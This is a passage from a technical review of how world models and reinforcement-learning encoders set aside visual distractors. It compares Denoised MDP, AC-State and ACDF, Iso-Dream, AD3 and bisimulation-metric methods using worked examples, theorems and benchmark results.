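All these results come from a simpler version of the model that has x and y but no z, so it can set aside only what is uncontrollable. A block that the arm pushes across the desk has to go into x, as does the startled bird, because y can't respond to actions. The RoboDesk drawings don't show whether the full model would have kept the blocks out of x.

Wang and colleagues left out z because the full model took longer to train (26 hours instead of 23 in one comparison) and sometimes earned lower returns. They compared the two versions only on Cheetah Run, which by their own classification has no controllable but irrelevant information, so z could only add complexity. The experiments therefore support separating by controllability but provide almost no evidence about the paper's proposed three-way division.

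### Later results

Later comparisons have been less favourable. On Cartpole Swingup with varied backgrounds, *Rethinking State Disentanglement in Causal Reinforcement Learning* reports a score of 133 for the Denoised MDP, compared with 122 for TIA and 167 for DreamerV3. *AD3* included distractors that resemble the agent and found that the Denoised MDP's division was "not as expected on most tasks", which made learning fail. With these distractors, plain Dreamer did better than every method except AD3. The paper attributes this to Dreamer keeping all the useful information, whereas a wrong division can hide some of it from the policy.

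Ma and colleagues also measured low returns on a benchmark that changes the colours of the agent's body and the floor. They suggest two reasons: the Denoised MDP doesn't increase the weight of the reward loss, and its original Control Suite tests added distractors only to irrelevant parts of the scene. In principle y could store the body's colour, just as it can store the camera's position, because one decoder combines everything, but training may not find that division.

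In 2025, Sun and colleagues ran the original Denoised MDP code on six tasks with video backgrounds, tuning it for the four that the original paper had not covered. It did worse than RePo and their own method, MInCo, neither of which reconstructs images. They attribute this to the image loss, and note that methods that divide the state still use shared layers to reconstruct images and predict the dynamics.

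The gap is widest on the robot tasks set in real indoor scenes. Freed and colleagues (2026) list Denoised MDP returns of 155 for lifting a cube and 71 for turning a tap. A DreamerV3 model with less than a tenth as many parameters reached 435 and 105, and the larger DreamerV3-12M reached 851 on the tap. The Denoised MDP figures come from three runs in *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), which describes the method as having high variance and moderate performance under distraction. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the Denoised MDP builds on a much older Dreamer. But the room also stays fixed throughout each episode, and the loss does least to move that kind of background out of x.

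*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) separates the same four kinds of information in a much larger model. It starts from a pretrained 350-million-parameter world model of the Dreamer 4 type and re-encodes each frame into four groups, one for each combination of controllable or not and reward-relevant or not. Unlike a Denoised MDP, the model keeps all four groups, and it learns to predict reward from the two reward-relevant groups together. It therefore does not require the reward to be additive and could handle the second curtain reward.

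On a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1, planning with this model scored 0.199 on ten familiar tasks, compared with 0.175 for the model it started from. On six variants with a new background, object or maze, it scored 0.307, compared with 0.246. When only the background changed, most of the resulting change occurred outside the reward-relevant groups.

However, the division is looser than in a Denoised MDP. Only the controllable groups receive the action as an input, but every group is computed from the whole frame, which shows what the action did. One dynamics model with access to the actions predicts all four groups, so the uncontrollable groups could also contain information about the agent. The planner's own reward predictor isn't restricted to the reward-relevant groups either, so the higher scores don't show that the planner benefited from ignoring the other groups.

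## AC-State and Iso-Dream: finding the controllable state by predicting actions

A Denoised MDP has to model the whole scene, including the background, before it can separate out the uncontrollable part. Inverse dynamics avoids this by predicting the action instead of the image. The model receives the latent states before and after a step and predicts which action the agent took. If the walker's knee has bent, the knee motor probably ran. The traffic behind the walker doesn't help predict the action, because it would have moved the same way whatever the walker did.

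### Why the noise cancels

The exogenous block MDP makes this argument exact. Suppose the agent chooses action a with a probability π(a | s) that depends on its own state s but not on the distractor ξ. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each action, given everything before and after the step:

P(a | s, ξ, s′, ξ′) = π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a) p(ξ′ | ξ) / Σ_b π(b | s) p(s′ | s, b) p(ξ′ | ξ)

The factor p(ξ′ | ξ) appears in the numerator and in every term of the sum, so it cancels. The best possible prediction therefore depends only on s and s′. The number of pixels the distractor covers strongly affects a reconstruction loss, and its predictability affects self-prediction, but neither affects this prediction.

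The cancellation fails if the agent's choices depend on the distractor. In recordings of a driver who brakes at red lights, the light helps predict the braking, so training the model to predict actions encourages it to encode the light, even though the driver doesn't control it. Choosing actions at random avoids this problem.

The argument also shows only that storing the distractor doesn't improve action prediction. An encoder that keeps the entire image predicts actions just as well as one that keeps only s, so removing the distractor also requires limiting what the encoder can store.

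### What a single step can miss

Efroni and colleagues warned of the opposite error, in which one-step action prediction discards things the agent controls. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) illustrate it with a ring of six states in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. In the version used here, which adds one action, an agent lives in a ring of six rooms, numbered clockwise, and can move clockwise, move anticlockwise or stay.

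An encoder could give the same code to opposite rooms (1 and 4, 2 and 5, 3 and 6). Moving clockwise from room 1 to room 2 would then change the code in the same way as moving from 4 to 5. Moving anticlockwise would change it differently, and staying wouldn't change it. The model could therefore identify every action, even though its latent state doesn't encode which side of the ring the agent is on.

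Predicting the first action of a two-step journey reveals the mistake. From room 1, the agent can reach room 2 by moving clockwise and then staying, or by staying and then moving clockwise. It can reach room 5 only by moving anticlockwise twice. If rooms 2 and 5 share a code, all three journeys have the same start and end codes, and with random actions the model's average loss on them is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Giving the rooms separate codes reduces the loss to 0.46 nats.

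### From PPE to AC-State

The algorithm that Efroni and colleagues proposed, Predictive Path Elimination (PPE), predicts whole sequences of actions. It builds up a list of sequences, one for each state the agent can reach:

1. It extends every sequence on the list by each possible action.
2. It runs the extended sequences many times, in random order, and records the final image each time.
3. It trains a classifier to tell from the final image which sequence the agent followed.
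4. If the classifier can't distinguish two sequences, they have probably led to the same controllable state, so PPE deletes one of them.

PPE needs every episode to begin in nearly the same state, which is impractical for most robots. Lamb and colleagues removed this requirement with AC-State, which can learn from one long, uninterrupted run. It trains an encoder f on pairs of images that are k steps apart, and the loss is

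−ln P(a_t | f(o_t), f(o_{t+k}), k)

where a_t is the first action after image o_t, and k varies at random between 1 and a maximum horizon K. Many encoders reach the lowest possible loss, including one that stores everything. AC-State selects the one with the fewest distinct outputs.

Their theorem states that this encoder recovers the controllable state exactly, under the following assumptions:

- The controllable state has finitely many values, and the agent can get from any value to any other in at most D steps. D is called the diameter.
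- The same action in the same controllable state always has the same result.
- The distractor evolves independently of the controllable state and the actions.
- The actions in the training data don't depend on the distractor, and they cover every controllable state and action.
- The horizon K is at least D.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data. The first half of its proof extends the cancellation above from one step to k steps, which shows that the encoder never needs to give two images different codes just because their distractors differ. The second half is an argument that merging any two controllable states would increase the loss. Together, the two halves would guarantee that the encoder removes distractors in the strict sense of perfect denoising, without any reward.

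Lamb and colleagues tested AC-State on a real robot arm that moved among nine positions, surrounded by a television, flashing lights and toy drinking birds. They collected 14,000 images over six hours of random movement. Afterwards they trained a probe to read the arm's position from each model's latent state, and compared the transitions between latent states with the true ones:

| Training objective | Arm position recovered | Error in learned transitions |
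|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 20.8% | 82.2% |
| Contrastive loss | 33.1% | 66.1% |
| One-step action prediction | 86.8% | 16.6% |
| AC-State | 99.8% | 0.5% |

The one-step model merged the three positions in the middle row of the grid, an error the theory predicts. A decoder trained on AC-State's codes drew the arm in the right place and left the television blank.

In another test, the image showed nine mazes, each with its own agent, and the recorded actions controlled only one of the agents. The distractors looked exactly like the controlled agent, yet AC-State recovered all 68 of that agent's positions and the transitions between them. However, it needed more than 68 codes. Its transition error was 4.4% with a limit of 70 codes and zero with a limit of 80. Some positions must therefore have had more than one code, so the trained encoder was not quite the minimal one in the theorem.

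AC-State also ignored random vertical camera movements in images of a real house, a kind of distractor that TIA's mask can't represent. This result is weaker evidence, though, because the "action" the model had to predict was the identity of the next viewpoint, so the training signal directly contained the agent's location.

### Witness distance and the flaw in the theorem

The second half of the proof is wrong. In *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*, Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) found that a horizon equal to the diameter can be too short, and that sometimes no horizon is long enough.

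The proof depends on the witness distance between two controllable states, which is the smallest number k such that the agent can reach either of them in exactly k steps from some third state. At that distance, no first action can lead to both states. If one did, the agent could reach either from the next state in k − 1 steps, and k would not be the smallest. Knowing which state the agent reached therefore helps to identify the first action, so an encoder that merges the two has a higher loss. Lamb and colleagues implicitly assumed that the witness distance never exceeds the diameter.

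A four-state example refutes this. It can be pictured as a small railway with a station called home and two loops. Turning left at home takes the train to L1, then L2, then home again. Turning right takes it to R1 and then home. Home is the only place where the action makes a difference. The diameter is 3, because a train at L1 needs three steps to reach R1. The table shows where a train that starts at home can be after k steps, depending on its first turn:

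| Steps k | First turn left | First turn right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L1 | R1 |
| 2 | L2 | Home |
| 3 | Home | L1 or R1 |
| 4 | L1 or R1 | Home or L2 |

L2 and R1 first occur in the same row at k = 4, so their witness distance is 4. With a horizon of 3, the encoder can merge them without hurting action prediction. The model receives k as an input, so it can treat the shared code as L2 after two steps and as R1 after one or three. This no longer works at k = 4, because the first turn was left if the state is R1 and right if it is L2.

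A longer horizon solves this case. Levine and colleagues prove that every finite witness distance is at most 2D² + D, where D is the diameter. For a diameter of 3 the bound is 21, far above the 4 steps needed here, but they also construct environments in which the required horizon grows with the square of the diameter.

No horizon helps if the witness distance is infinite. Suppose the right-hand loop also has two stops, R1 and R2, so that both loops take three steps. The train then returns home every three steps whichever way it turns, so the dynamics are periodic. A train that leaves home is at L1 or R1 after one step and at L2 or R2 after two, and after three steps its first turn no longer affects where it is. Predicting that turn requires knowing which loop the train is on but never how far along it is, so AC-State merges L1 with L2 and R1 with R2.

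The resulting model can't predict when the train will get home. The code after "left loop" is sometimes "left loop" again and sometimes "home", even though the true dynamics are deterministic.

### Adding a forward model

ACDF, the corrected algorithm, turns this symptom into a training signal. It uses the longer horizon and adds a second loss:

−ln g( f(o_{t+1}) | f(o_t), a_t )

Here g is a forward model that predicts the next code from the current code and the action. When L1 and L2 share a code, g can only guess evenly between "left loop" and "home", with a loss of 0.69 nats. Separate codes reduce this loss to zero. Adding the distractor back would not lower the forward loss, because the controllable state is already perfectly predictable without it. ACDF still selects the encoder with the fewest codes.

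The longer horizon is still necessary with the forward model. In the first railway, L2 and R1 both lead home whatever the action, so g predicts perfectly even when they share a code. Levine and colleagues prove that, with both changes, ACDF finds a correct encoder. On a periodic version of the nine-maze test, ACDF succeeded in 19 of 20 training runs, compared with 1 of 20 for AC-State. On the original version, both succeeded every time.

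Levine and colleagues describe the failures of AC-State as "edge cases", since a single state in which the agent can stay put is enough to make a horizon of D sufficient. The ring of six rooms, which Lamb and colleagues present without a stay action, has no such state. The agent alternates between odd and even rooms, and multi-step prediction can't separate room 1 from room 4, however long the horizon. A forward model doesn't separate them either. By the definition that Levine and colleagues use, merging the two rooms is not a mistake, because the agent can't influence whether it will be in an odd or an even room at a given time, just as it can't influence a clock on the wall.

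Levine and colleagues show that a minimal encoder is not always unique when a distractor is as regular as a clock. Suppose the agent can switch one lamp or leave it alone, while a second lamp switches itself at every step. Whether the first lamp is on describes the controllable state, but so does whether the two lamps match. Both descriptions have two values, and each action has a fixed effect on either one. ACDF could learn the second description, and then changing only the distractor would change the latent state. The guarantee is therefore slightly weaker than perfect denoising in such cases.

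### What remains unproved

None of this covers the walker, because its state consists of eighteen real numbers and, as Lamb and colleagues acknowledge, assuming finitely many states rules out continuous control. Dividing each number into ten intervals would give 10¹⁸ states, far too many to visit. It would also break the assumption of deterministic dynamics, because two poses in the same discrete state can move to different states after the same action.

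The theorems describe an encoder that minimises the loss exactly, with unlimited data, but they don't show that training a neural network will find it. The theoretical procedure minimises the prediction loss first and then the number of codes, whereas the practical one minimises the sum of the prediction loss and an information penalty. A strong enough penalty could remove part of the controllable state. Levine and colleagues also assume that the set of possible images is finite, although they regard this as a technical limitation of the proof.

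Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) apply the idea to continuous actions in *Sensorimotor World Models*. They train an encoder with a self-prediction loss and a one-step action-prediction loss, which also prevents collapse. They claim no guarantee and treat the finite-state theorems only as motivation, since none of them transfers to this setting. In one test, the images showed a dot that the agent could move and another that wandered at random. The latent state had 64 dimensions but varied almost entirely along two of them, as expected if it contained only the controlled dot's position.

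This doesn't show that action prediction alone removed the second dot, because self-prediction also discourages storing random movement. A dot on a fixed orbit would be a harder test of the method, because storing it wouldn't increase either loss.

### Iso-Dream keeps the other cars

A driving agent has to avoid other cars, so a latent state that excludes everything it can't control is poorly suited to the task. *Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses inverse dynamics to partition the state instead of removing information. Its model is a modified Dreamer with three branches. The first predicts its next state using the agent's action, the second predicts its next state without the action, and the third stores whatever stays still. Each branch produces an image, and masks combine the images as in TIA. Training a small network to infer the action from two successive states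 of the first branch encourages that branch to represent what the agent controls.

The designer then decides whether the policy receives the second branch. It is left out for the walker with a video background but included for driving. Because the second branch doesn't depend on the agent's actions, the model can predict where the other cars will go before the agent chooses an action. The policy then receives the agent's own state together with a weighted combination of the other cars' present and predicted states.

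Iso-Dream's inverse loss was too weak to enforce the split. In some training runs, the first branch captured all the movement in the scene and the second learned almost nothing. The loss allows this because a branch that encodes everything, both the walker and the video, can still predict actions well. AC-State deals with this problem by minimising the number of codes, but Iso-Dream has no equivalent.

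*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) addressed this in an extended version, Iso-Dream++. During training, each branch receives several hypothetical actions from the same starting state. One new loss rewards the first branch for predicting different outcomes, and another penalises the second branch for doing so. The average return over four Control Suite tasks with simple video backgrounds rose from 779 for the original model to 847, compared with 536 for DreamerV2 and 297 for the Denoised MDP. On Hopper Stand, the variation between results shrank to about a ninth of its former size. The new losses make a good split more likely but don't guarantee it, because a copy of the video in the first branch would be the same for every hypothetical action, so neither loss would penalise it.

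The driving test used a simulated highway with 30 other vehicles. The agent earned reward for distance covered and lost some for collisions and steering. After 500,000 steps, Iso-Dream++ averaged a return of about 60, compared with 25 for the Denoised MDP and 10 for DreamerV2. Returns were much lower when the policy didn't receive predictions of the other cars' movements, which supports the decision to keep uncontrollable information when it matters to the task. Predicting 15 steps ahead worked no better than predicting 5.

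The assumption that other cars ignore the agent also fails in real traffic, because drivers slow down when someone moves into their lane. Iso-Dream++ includes a gate that can let the agent's state influence the second branch. The policy uses this gate only for the first predicted step. The agent tended to stay behind the car in front without the gate but learned to overtake with it, apparently because it could predict that others would make room.

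Deciding which branches the policy needs still takes prior knowledge. Pan and colleagues tried to use one architecture for every benchmark but found that the benchmarks had different requirements.

### AD3 and distractors that look like the agent

A second walker in the background, replaying recorded movements, is a harder distractor than traffic. It has the same shape as the agent and moves in the same way, so only its lack of response to the agent's actions gives it away. *AD3* handles this case by applying inverse dynamics to the distractor:

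1. A network receives two successive states and the agent's action, and outputs an "implicit action" for the distractor.
2. A second network has to predict the next state from the current state, the agent's action and the implicit action. Since it already has the agent's action, the implicit action only needs to supply what the agent didn't cause.
3. The implicit action consists of a few discrete codes, which prevents the first network from simply copying the next state into it.
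4. As in TIA, a task model and a distractor model then reconstruct the scene together, but the distractor model receives the implicit action.

The researchers tested four choices of action input for the distractor's model, on Cheetah Run and Walker Run with a similar-looking body in the background. When that model received the agent's action, as in TIA, the two models swapped roles and the policy no longer had information about the agent's body. When it received no action, as in Iso-Dream, the task model stored both bodies. Using the distractor's true recorded actions separated the two bodies cleanly, and using its inferred actions worked about as well.

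Dreamer's KL loss may explain this. Without an action, the distractor model can't predict the lookalike's next movement any better than the task model can, so encoding the lookalike in the distractor model doesn't lower the loss. The implicit action makes the lookalike's movements predictable in the distractor model only. The network infers this action from the frame that the model is about to encode, so the action gives the model information about that frame without a KL penalty.

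Replacing the discrete codes with another form of quantisation reduced the return on Walker Run with a lookalike from 435 to 245, and leaving the agent's action out of the first step reduced it to 240. As with the Denoised MDP, the evidence for the separation consists of returns and reconstructed images, and a copy of the distractor in the task model might not show up in either.

### Relevant but uncontrollable

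AC-State keeps information about an obstacle that blocks the robot arm, because the obstacle changes what the actions do. Its training objective doesn't require it to keep a marker that shows where the arm should go. In Reacher, the arm moves in the same way wherever the target is, so the target's position, like the background video, doesn't help predict the action. The minimal encoder therefore gives the same code to every target position. If the target were equally likely to be on the left or the right, a policy that relied on this code would choose the correct side half the time, however long it trained.

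This is consistent with the theorem. Lamb and colleagues state that the controllable state is sufficient for optimal behaviour if the reward doesn't depend on the noise. In Reacher, the reward depends on the goal, which counts as noise because the agent can't control it. A representation that discards everything uncontrollable therefore discards the goal too.

Other vehicles can belong inside or outside the controllable state. Lamb and colleagues give the example of a divided freeway, where a driver can safely ignore the cars on the far side of the barrier. But the car ahead can stop the agent from moving. Leaving it out of the controllable state violates the independence assumption, as with the duck that blocks the path. If the state includes it, the same action no longer always has the same result, because the other driver may brake. A trained encoder might still learn to represent the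 car from the few moments when it obstructs the agent, but the agent needs to detect the car well before it becomes an obstruction.

The latent state may lose information even about objects that the agent can move, if the agent affects them only through occasional contact. In a block-pushing task, Ivashkov and colleagues found that their latent state gave a less accurate estimate of the block's orientation than a model trained without action prediction.

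Adding a reward loss encourages the encoder to keep the target, and Iso-Dream's driving version predicts reward from both the controllable and uncontrollable branches. But the encoder then relies on reward, so it has the same difficulty as TIA when rewards are rare.

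## Bisimulation metrics: what a test of 370 task settings found

Action prediction can discard the target in Reacher because the target's position doesn't change what the actions do. Bisimulation keeps the target, because this rule compares states by the rewards they lead to. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to the same groups of bisimilar states. More precisely, a way of grouping states is a bisimulation if any two states s and t in the same group satisfy

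R(s, a) = R(t, a) and P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a)

for every action a and every group G. Here R is the reward, and P(G | s, a) is the probability that the next state belongs to G.

The rule is brittle when rewards are continuous, since a difference of 0.001 in one reward is enough to separate two states. A bisimulation metric instead measures how differently two states behave:

d(s, t) = max_a [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ W(s, t, a) ]

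The first term is the difference in immediate reward, and γ discounts the future as before. W is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions of next states, which is the smallest average distance d that can be achieved by pairing the possible next states of s with those of t. Bisimilar states have a distance d of zero.

### Three poses and two backgrounds

Suppose a simplified walker can be steady, tipping or fallen. A steady walker earns a reward of 1 at every step and stays steady. A tipping walker earns 1 now but falls by the next step. A fallen walker earns nothing and stays down. The walker's actions make no difference, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The road behind the walker is sometimes empty and sometimes has a car on it.

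| Pair of states | Reward difference | 0.9 × distance between next states | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady with a car, steady with an empty road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tipping, fallen | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Steady, tipping | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Steady, fallen | 1 | 9 | 10 |

The distance in the bottom row solves d = 1 + 0.9d. The steady and tipping walkers earn the same reward now, so an encoder that only had to predict the current reward could give them the same latent state. The metric puts them 9 apart because the tipping walker is about to fall.

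The top row is zero regardless of how the traffic behaves. Let D be the largest distance between any two images that show the same pose. Any two such images have equal rewards, and their next images again share a pose, so D is at most 0.9D and must be zero. Luo and colleagues prove more generally that in any exogenous block MDP, two images with the same task state have a distance of zero. An encoder whose latent distances matched d would therefore remove the distractor.

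The metric also removes the startled bird in the curtain example, which AC-State would keep because the agent can affect it. But it keeps the sun even when the sun only adds to the reward, because the reward differs between bright and dull days. The sun is then a distractor by the definition used here, and even a perfect bisimulation metric doesn't remove it.

### How Deep Bisimulation for Control trains an encoder

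Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned the metric into a training loss. Their method, Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC), works as follows:

1. The training code draws a batch of recorded steps and pairs each one with another at random.
2. The encoder computes the latent states z_i and z_j of each pair.
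3. A learned dynamics model predicts a Gaussian distribution for each next latent state. For Gaussians, one version of the Wasserstein distance has a simple formula, which depends only on their means and spreads.
4. The encoder changes so that the distance between z_i and z_j comes closer to the reward difference plus the discounted distance between the predictions.

The loss is

( ‖z_i − z_j‖ − |r_i − r_j| − γ W_ij )²

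where a stop-gradient holds W_ij fixed. If two images have equal rewards, latent states 3 apart and predictions 2 apart, then with γ = 0.99 the target is 1.98 and the loss is about 1.04. Training pulls the two latent states together.

DBC is model-free in the sense that it trains its policy with the soft actor-critic algorithm (SAC) on real experience, never on imagined rollouts. It uses its dynamics model only to train the encoder, though Zhang and colleagues suggest the model could also support planning.

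In tests on nine Control Suite tasks, a reconstruction-based agent generally did best with clean backgrounds, but DBC did substantially better than the alternatives when the background was natural video. On a simulated highway, the DBC agent drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for plain SAC and 107 for DeepMDP.

*DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) is an older, simpler method that trains a latent state with two losses, one for predicting the reward and one for predicting the distribution of the next latent state. In theory, these losses are connected to bisimulation in only one direction. They ensure that images with nearby latent states behave alike, but they still allow the model to give distant latent states to images that behave alike. A perfect DeepMDP can therefore store the traffic, which DBC's extra loss is meant to prevent.

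### Where the loss departs from the metric

Finding the maximum over all actions is impractical when actions are continuous, so DBC and its successors use an on-policy metric, which compares only what happens under the agent's current policy. This weakens the guarantee. Suppose one action earns 0.9 now and nothing later, and another earns nothing now and 1 at the next step. With γ = 0.9, they are equally good. A policy that picks the first when a car is passing in the background and the second when the road is empty is optimal, yet the on-policy distance between two states that differ only in this background is at least 0.9. Luo and colleagues use a similar counterexample to show that the metric may fail to remove distractors even once the policy is optimal. A policy can behave this way only if its latent state shows the car, so an encoder that ignores the background would continue to ignore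 it, but the loss doesn't always remove background information that an encoder has started to store.

Another problem is that the on-policy metric uses average rewards under the current policy, while the training code compares single rewards collected under older policies. If random actions in some state earn 0 or 1 with equal probability, two recordings of that state differ in reward by 0.5 on average, although the true distance is zero. A later method called RAP corrects for this by subtracting the variances of the two rewards from their average squared difference. In this example the average squared difference is 0.5 and each variance is 0.25, so the corrected distance is √(0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25) = 0.

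The learned dynamics model adds errors of its own. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, show that these errors can make the distances between latent states grow without bound. Suppose the model always predicts next latent states 1.1 times as far apart as the present ones. With equal rewards and γ = 0.99, the target distance is 1.089 times the present distance, so training keeps pushing the latent states apart. A true bisimulation distance can't exceed the range of rewards divided by 1 − γ, which is 100 for rewards between 0 and 1. Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong prevent the unbounded growth by capping the length of the latent vectors at half that limit.

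Sparse rewards cause the opposite failure, collapse. If the environment is deterministic, the average on-policy distance between two states equals their average reward difference divided by 1 − γ. When only one step in a thousand earns a reward of 1, that average distance is about 0.2. Before the agent has earned any reward, the distance is zero, so an encoder that matches the metric gives every image the same code.

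Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong counter collapse by adding an inverse dynamics loss and a reward for reaching states that the model predicts badly. Their version learned a sparse-reward Cartpole task with video, in which the agent swings up a pole and balances it, while DBC made no progress. However, when distractors were present, their version was only slightly faster than plain SAC, which uses no metric.

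Even a DBC encoder that works as intended may store some distractors. According to *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026), DBC can capture noise that is correlated over time because its objective includes a predictive transition model. Self-prediction has the same weakness, since a video played in order is predictable.

### Seven agents in 370 settings

The original evidence for these methods was mostly returns on tasks with greyscale video backgrounds. To test whether the metric caused the gains, Luo and colleagues compared five metric methods with two baselines, SAC and DeepMDP. All seven agents learn their policies with SAC, so none of them plans or trains on imagined experience, but five of the seven learn a latent transition model.

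| Agent | Metric loss | Self-prediction | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | No | No | Learns from reward alone |
| DeepMDP | No | Yes | Also predicts reward |
| DBC | Yes | Yes | Also predicts reward |
| DBC-normed | Yes | Yes | Caps the length of the latent vectors |
| MICo | Yes | No | Pairs next states at random |
| RAP | Yes | Yes | Corrects for random rewards |
| SimSR | Yes | Yes | Compares the angles of latent vectors of length one |

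MICo's random pairing avoids the search for the best pairing, but it can give a state a positive distance from itself. DBC-normed uses the cap from Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong but not their other two remedies, so the study doesn't test their full method.

In 20 Control Suite tasks, the agents received physical measurements plus between 2 and 128 random numbers at every step, with a spread from 0.2 to 8. For six of the tasks, a harder version multiplied the combined signal and noise by a random matrix, so that no single input was pure signal. Another 14 tasks used images with six kinds of background: clean, a still photograph or a driving video in greyscale or colour, and random noise in every background pixel. The background filled between 93% and almost 100% of the image. The four photograph and video backgrounds also tested generalization, using new photographs or videos after training.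 Counting each task with each kind of noise gives 370 settings.

Besides returns, the test measured the denoising factor, (N − P) / (N + P), where N is the average latent distance between two random images and P is the average distance between images that differ only in the distractor. If random images are 4 apart on average and changing the background moves the latent state by 1, the factor is (4 − 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.6. Multiplying every distance by ten leaves the factor unchanged, so an encoder can't improve its score by spreading out its latent states uniformly.

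The factor depends on the agent's behaviour. A walker that stays lying on the floor produces images of nearly the same pose, which makes N small regardless of the encoder. Luo and colleagues therefore regard comparisons between agents with different policies as only a first indication.

### Returns with each background

The table gives average returns over the 14 image tasks, calculated from Luo and colleagues' results for each task. Training and testing used backgrounds of the same kind, drawn from the same set.

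| | Clean | Greyscale video | Colour video | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 675 | 654 | 645 | 497 |
| DeepMDP | 699 | 661 | 560 | 529 |
| DBC | 513 | 288 | 259 | 384 |
| DBC-normed | 692 | 481 | 470 | 465 |
| MICo | 707 | 709 | 695 | 526 |
| RAP | 801 | 726 | 618 | 618 |
| SimSR | 675 | 649 | 615 | 564 |

DBC, the method earlier comparisons usually used to represent metric learning, ranked last with every background. Each DBC update took about twice as long as a SAC update, while a DeepMDP update took 1.44 times as long.

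Greyscale video lowered SAC's average by just 3%, even though SAC has no mechanism for handling distractors. A method that scores well on this popular test may therefore have no special ability to handle them. New greyscale videos in testing also made little difference to SAC. New colour videos were harder, and every method struggled with new photographs, probably because training with one fixed picture gives an encoder no examples of a changing background.

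Pixel noise was the hardest setting overall. Luo and colleagues did not expect this and do not explain it. Dreamer had performed well with white noise in the TIA experiments. The agents here have no reconstruction loss, but their encoders still have to find a small moving body among pixels that all change at every step.

RAP's high scores may owe little to metric learning. The published code, which the study follows, gives the angle between latent vectors a weight of one millionth, and Luo and colleagues note that this "almost disables metric learning". RAP's lead with greyscale video also comes from one task, Reacher Easy, where it scored 972 and the next-best agent 314. Over the other 13 tasks, MICo averages 747 and RAP 707. Each image setting had only five training runs, and the results often varied greatly between them, so small differences in the table mean little.

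### Self-prediction and layer normalisation

On the tasks with physical measurements, SimSR had the highest return and denoising factor in most settings. It can't represent the metric accurately, because its distances never exceed 2, while the upper limit on the true distances in these tasks is between 100 and 400. Removing its self-prediction loss greatly reduced its returns, which suggests the metric was not the main reason for its success.

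SimSR also rescales its latent vectors, so Luo and colleagues tried giving the other agents a similar advantage. Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of a vector's components, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. They added it to the encoder's output on six tasks, each with 32 noise inputs of spread 8. The average returns were:

| | Without LayerNorm | With LayerNorm |
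|---|---|---|
| DeepMDP | 364 | 790 |
| SimSR | 776 | 772 |
| DBC-normed | 520 | 570 |
| SAC | 435 | 546 |
| MICo | 411 | 516 |
| RAP | 399 | 491 |
| DBC | 226 | 312 |

Adding LayerNorm more than doubled DeepMDP's average and brought it level with SimSR, even though DeepMDP uses no metric loss. The largest change was on Finger Turn Hard, a task in which a robotic finger must turn an object towards a small target. DeepMDP's return there rose from 168 to 926, while DBC's stayed below 100. The image encoders already had LayerNorm, and all the methods did much worse when the researchers removed it.

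### The metric loss on its own

An agent's encoder learns from several losses at once, and a better policy collects different data. To separate these effects, Luo and colleagues used a SAC agent to collect all the data and trained a second encoder on it with the loss they wanted to test. The second encoder did not affect the agent, so the data was comparable across losses.

The metric losses alone removed some of the noise, but self-prediction alone removed more. Adding reward prediction to self-prediction helped little. LayerNorm raised the denoising factor substantially for self-prediction but only modestly for the metric losses. Adding a metric loss to an encoder that already had self-prediction and LayerNorm generally didn't raise the factor.

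This is strong evidence that the metric was not responsible for the gains on these tasks. But the noise in the main version of this experiment was random at every step, and self-prediction is best at leaving out that kind of distractor. A looping video would be harder for self-prediction to leave out, while an exact bisimulation metric would still ignore it.

The returns with colour video are weak evidence of this difference. SAC and MICo, the two agents without self-prediction, lost 30 and 12 points compared with a clean background, while the other five lost between 60 and 254. But SAC's small loss depends on one task in which it happened to do far better with the video than without.

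*Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) offers some evidence that reward helps with such distractors. The paper's method sorts images into clusters by their approximate bisimulation distance to a set of learned prototypes. The researchers trained it with several distractors from the Distracting Control Suite at once and checked the clusters against the simulator's true states. The match improved steadily during training, but it stayed poor for an earlier method that clusters images by their dynamics without using reward. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the metric either.

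### What carries over to world models

The agents in the 370 settings use their latent state only to choose the next action. A world model also feeds its predictions back into itself for many steps, so a little background information that doesn't hurt SAC could distort a long imagined rollout. The seven agents might rank differently if they had to plan.

The components that did well are nevertheless already common in world models. DeepMDP with LayerNorm combines reward prediction, self-prediction, a value loss and a rescaled latent state, and TD-MPC2 uses close equivalents of all four. Anyone who adds a bisimulation loss to such a model should therefore also test the model without it, and measure what the latent state contains as well as the return.

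Researchers have continued to combine bisimulation with world models. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) adds an on-policy bisimulation loss to a world model that plans with predicted latent states. Freed and colleagues built VIBES inside Dreamer, using a form of bisimulation that compares whole histories of images and actions. Comparing histories avoids one of DBC's simplifications, treating a stack of three frames as the complete state of the world.

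## VIBES: bisimulation in place of reconstruction in Dreamer

A bisimulation loss needs rewards and predictions of the next latent state, and a Dreamer-style world model already has both. Two systems use this overlap to do without a decoder. HRSSM (Hybrid Recurrent State-Space Model, 2024) adds a bisimulation loss and a masking task to DreamerV3. VIBES, from Freed and colleagues, uses an objective that tests whether the latent state contains everything the agent's history reveals about rewards and later latent states. This objective doesn't use distances between latent states.

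### HRSSM: masking plus a bisimulation loss

*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* trains HRSSM as follows:

1. The training code divides each recorded sequence into blocks, 10 by 10 pixels and four frames long, and hides half of them at random.
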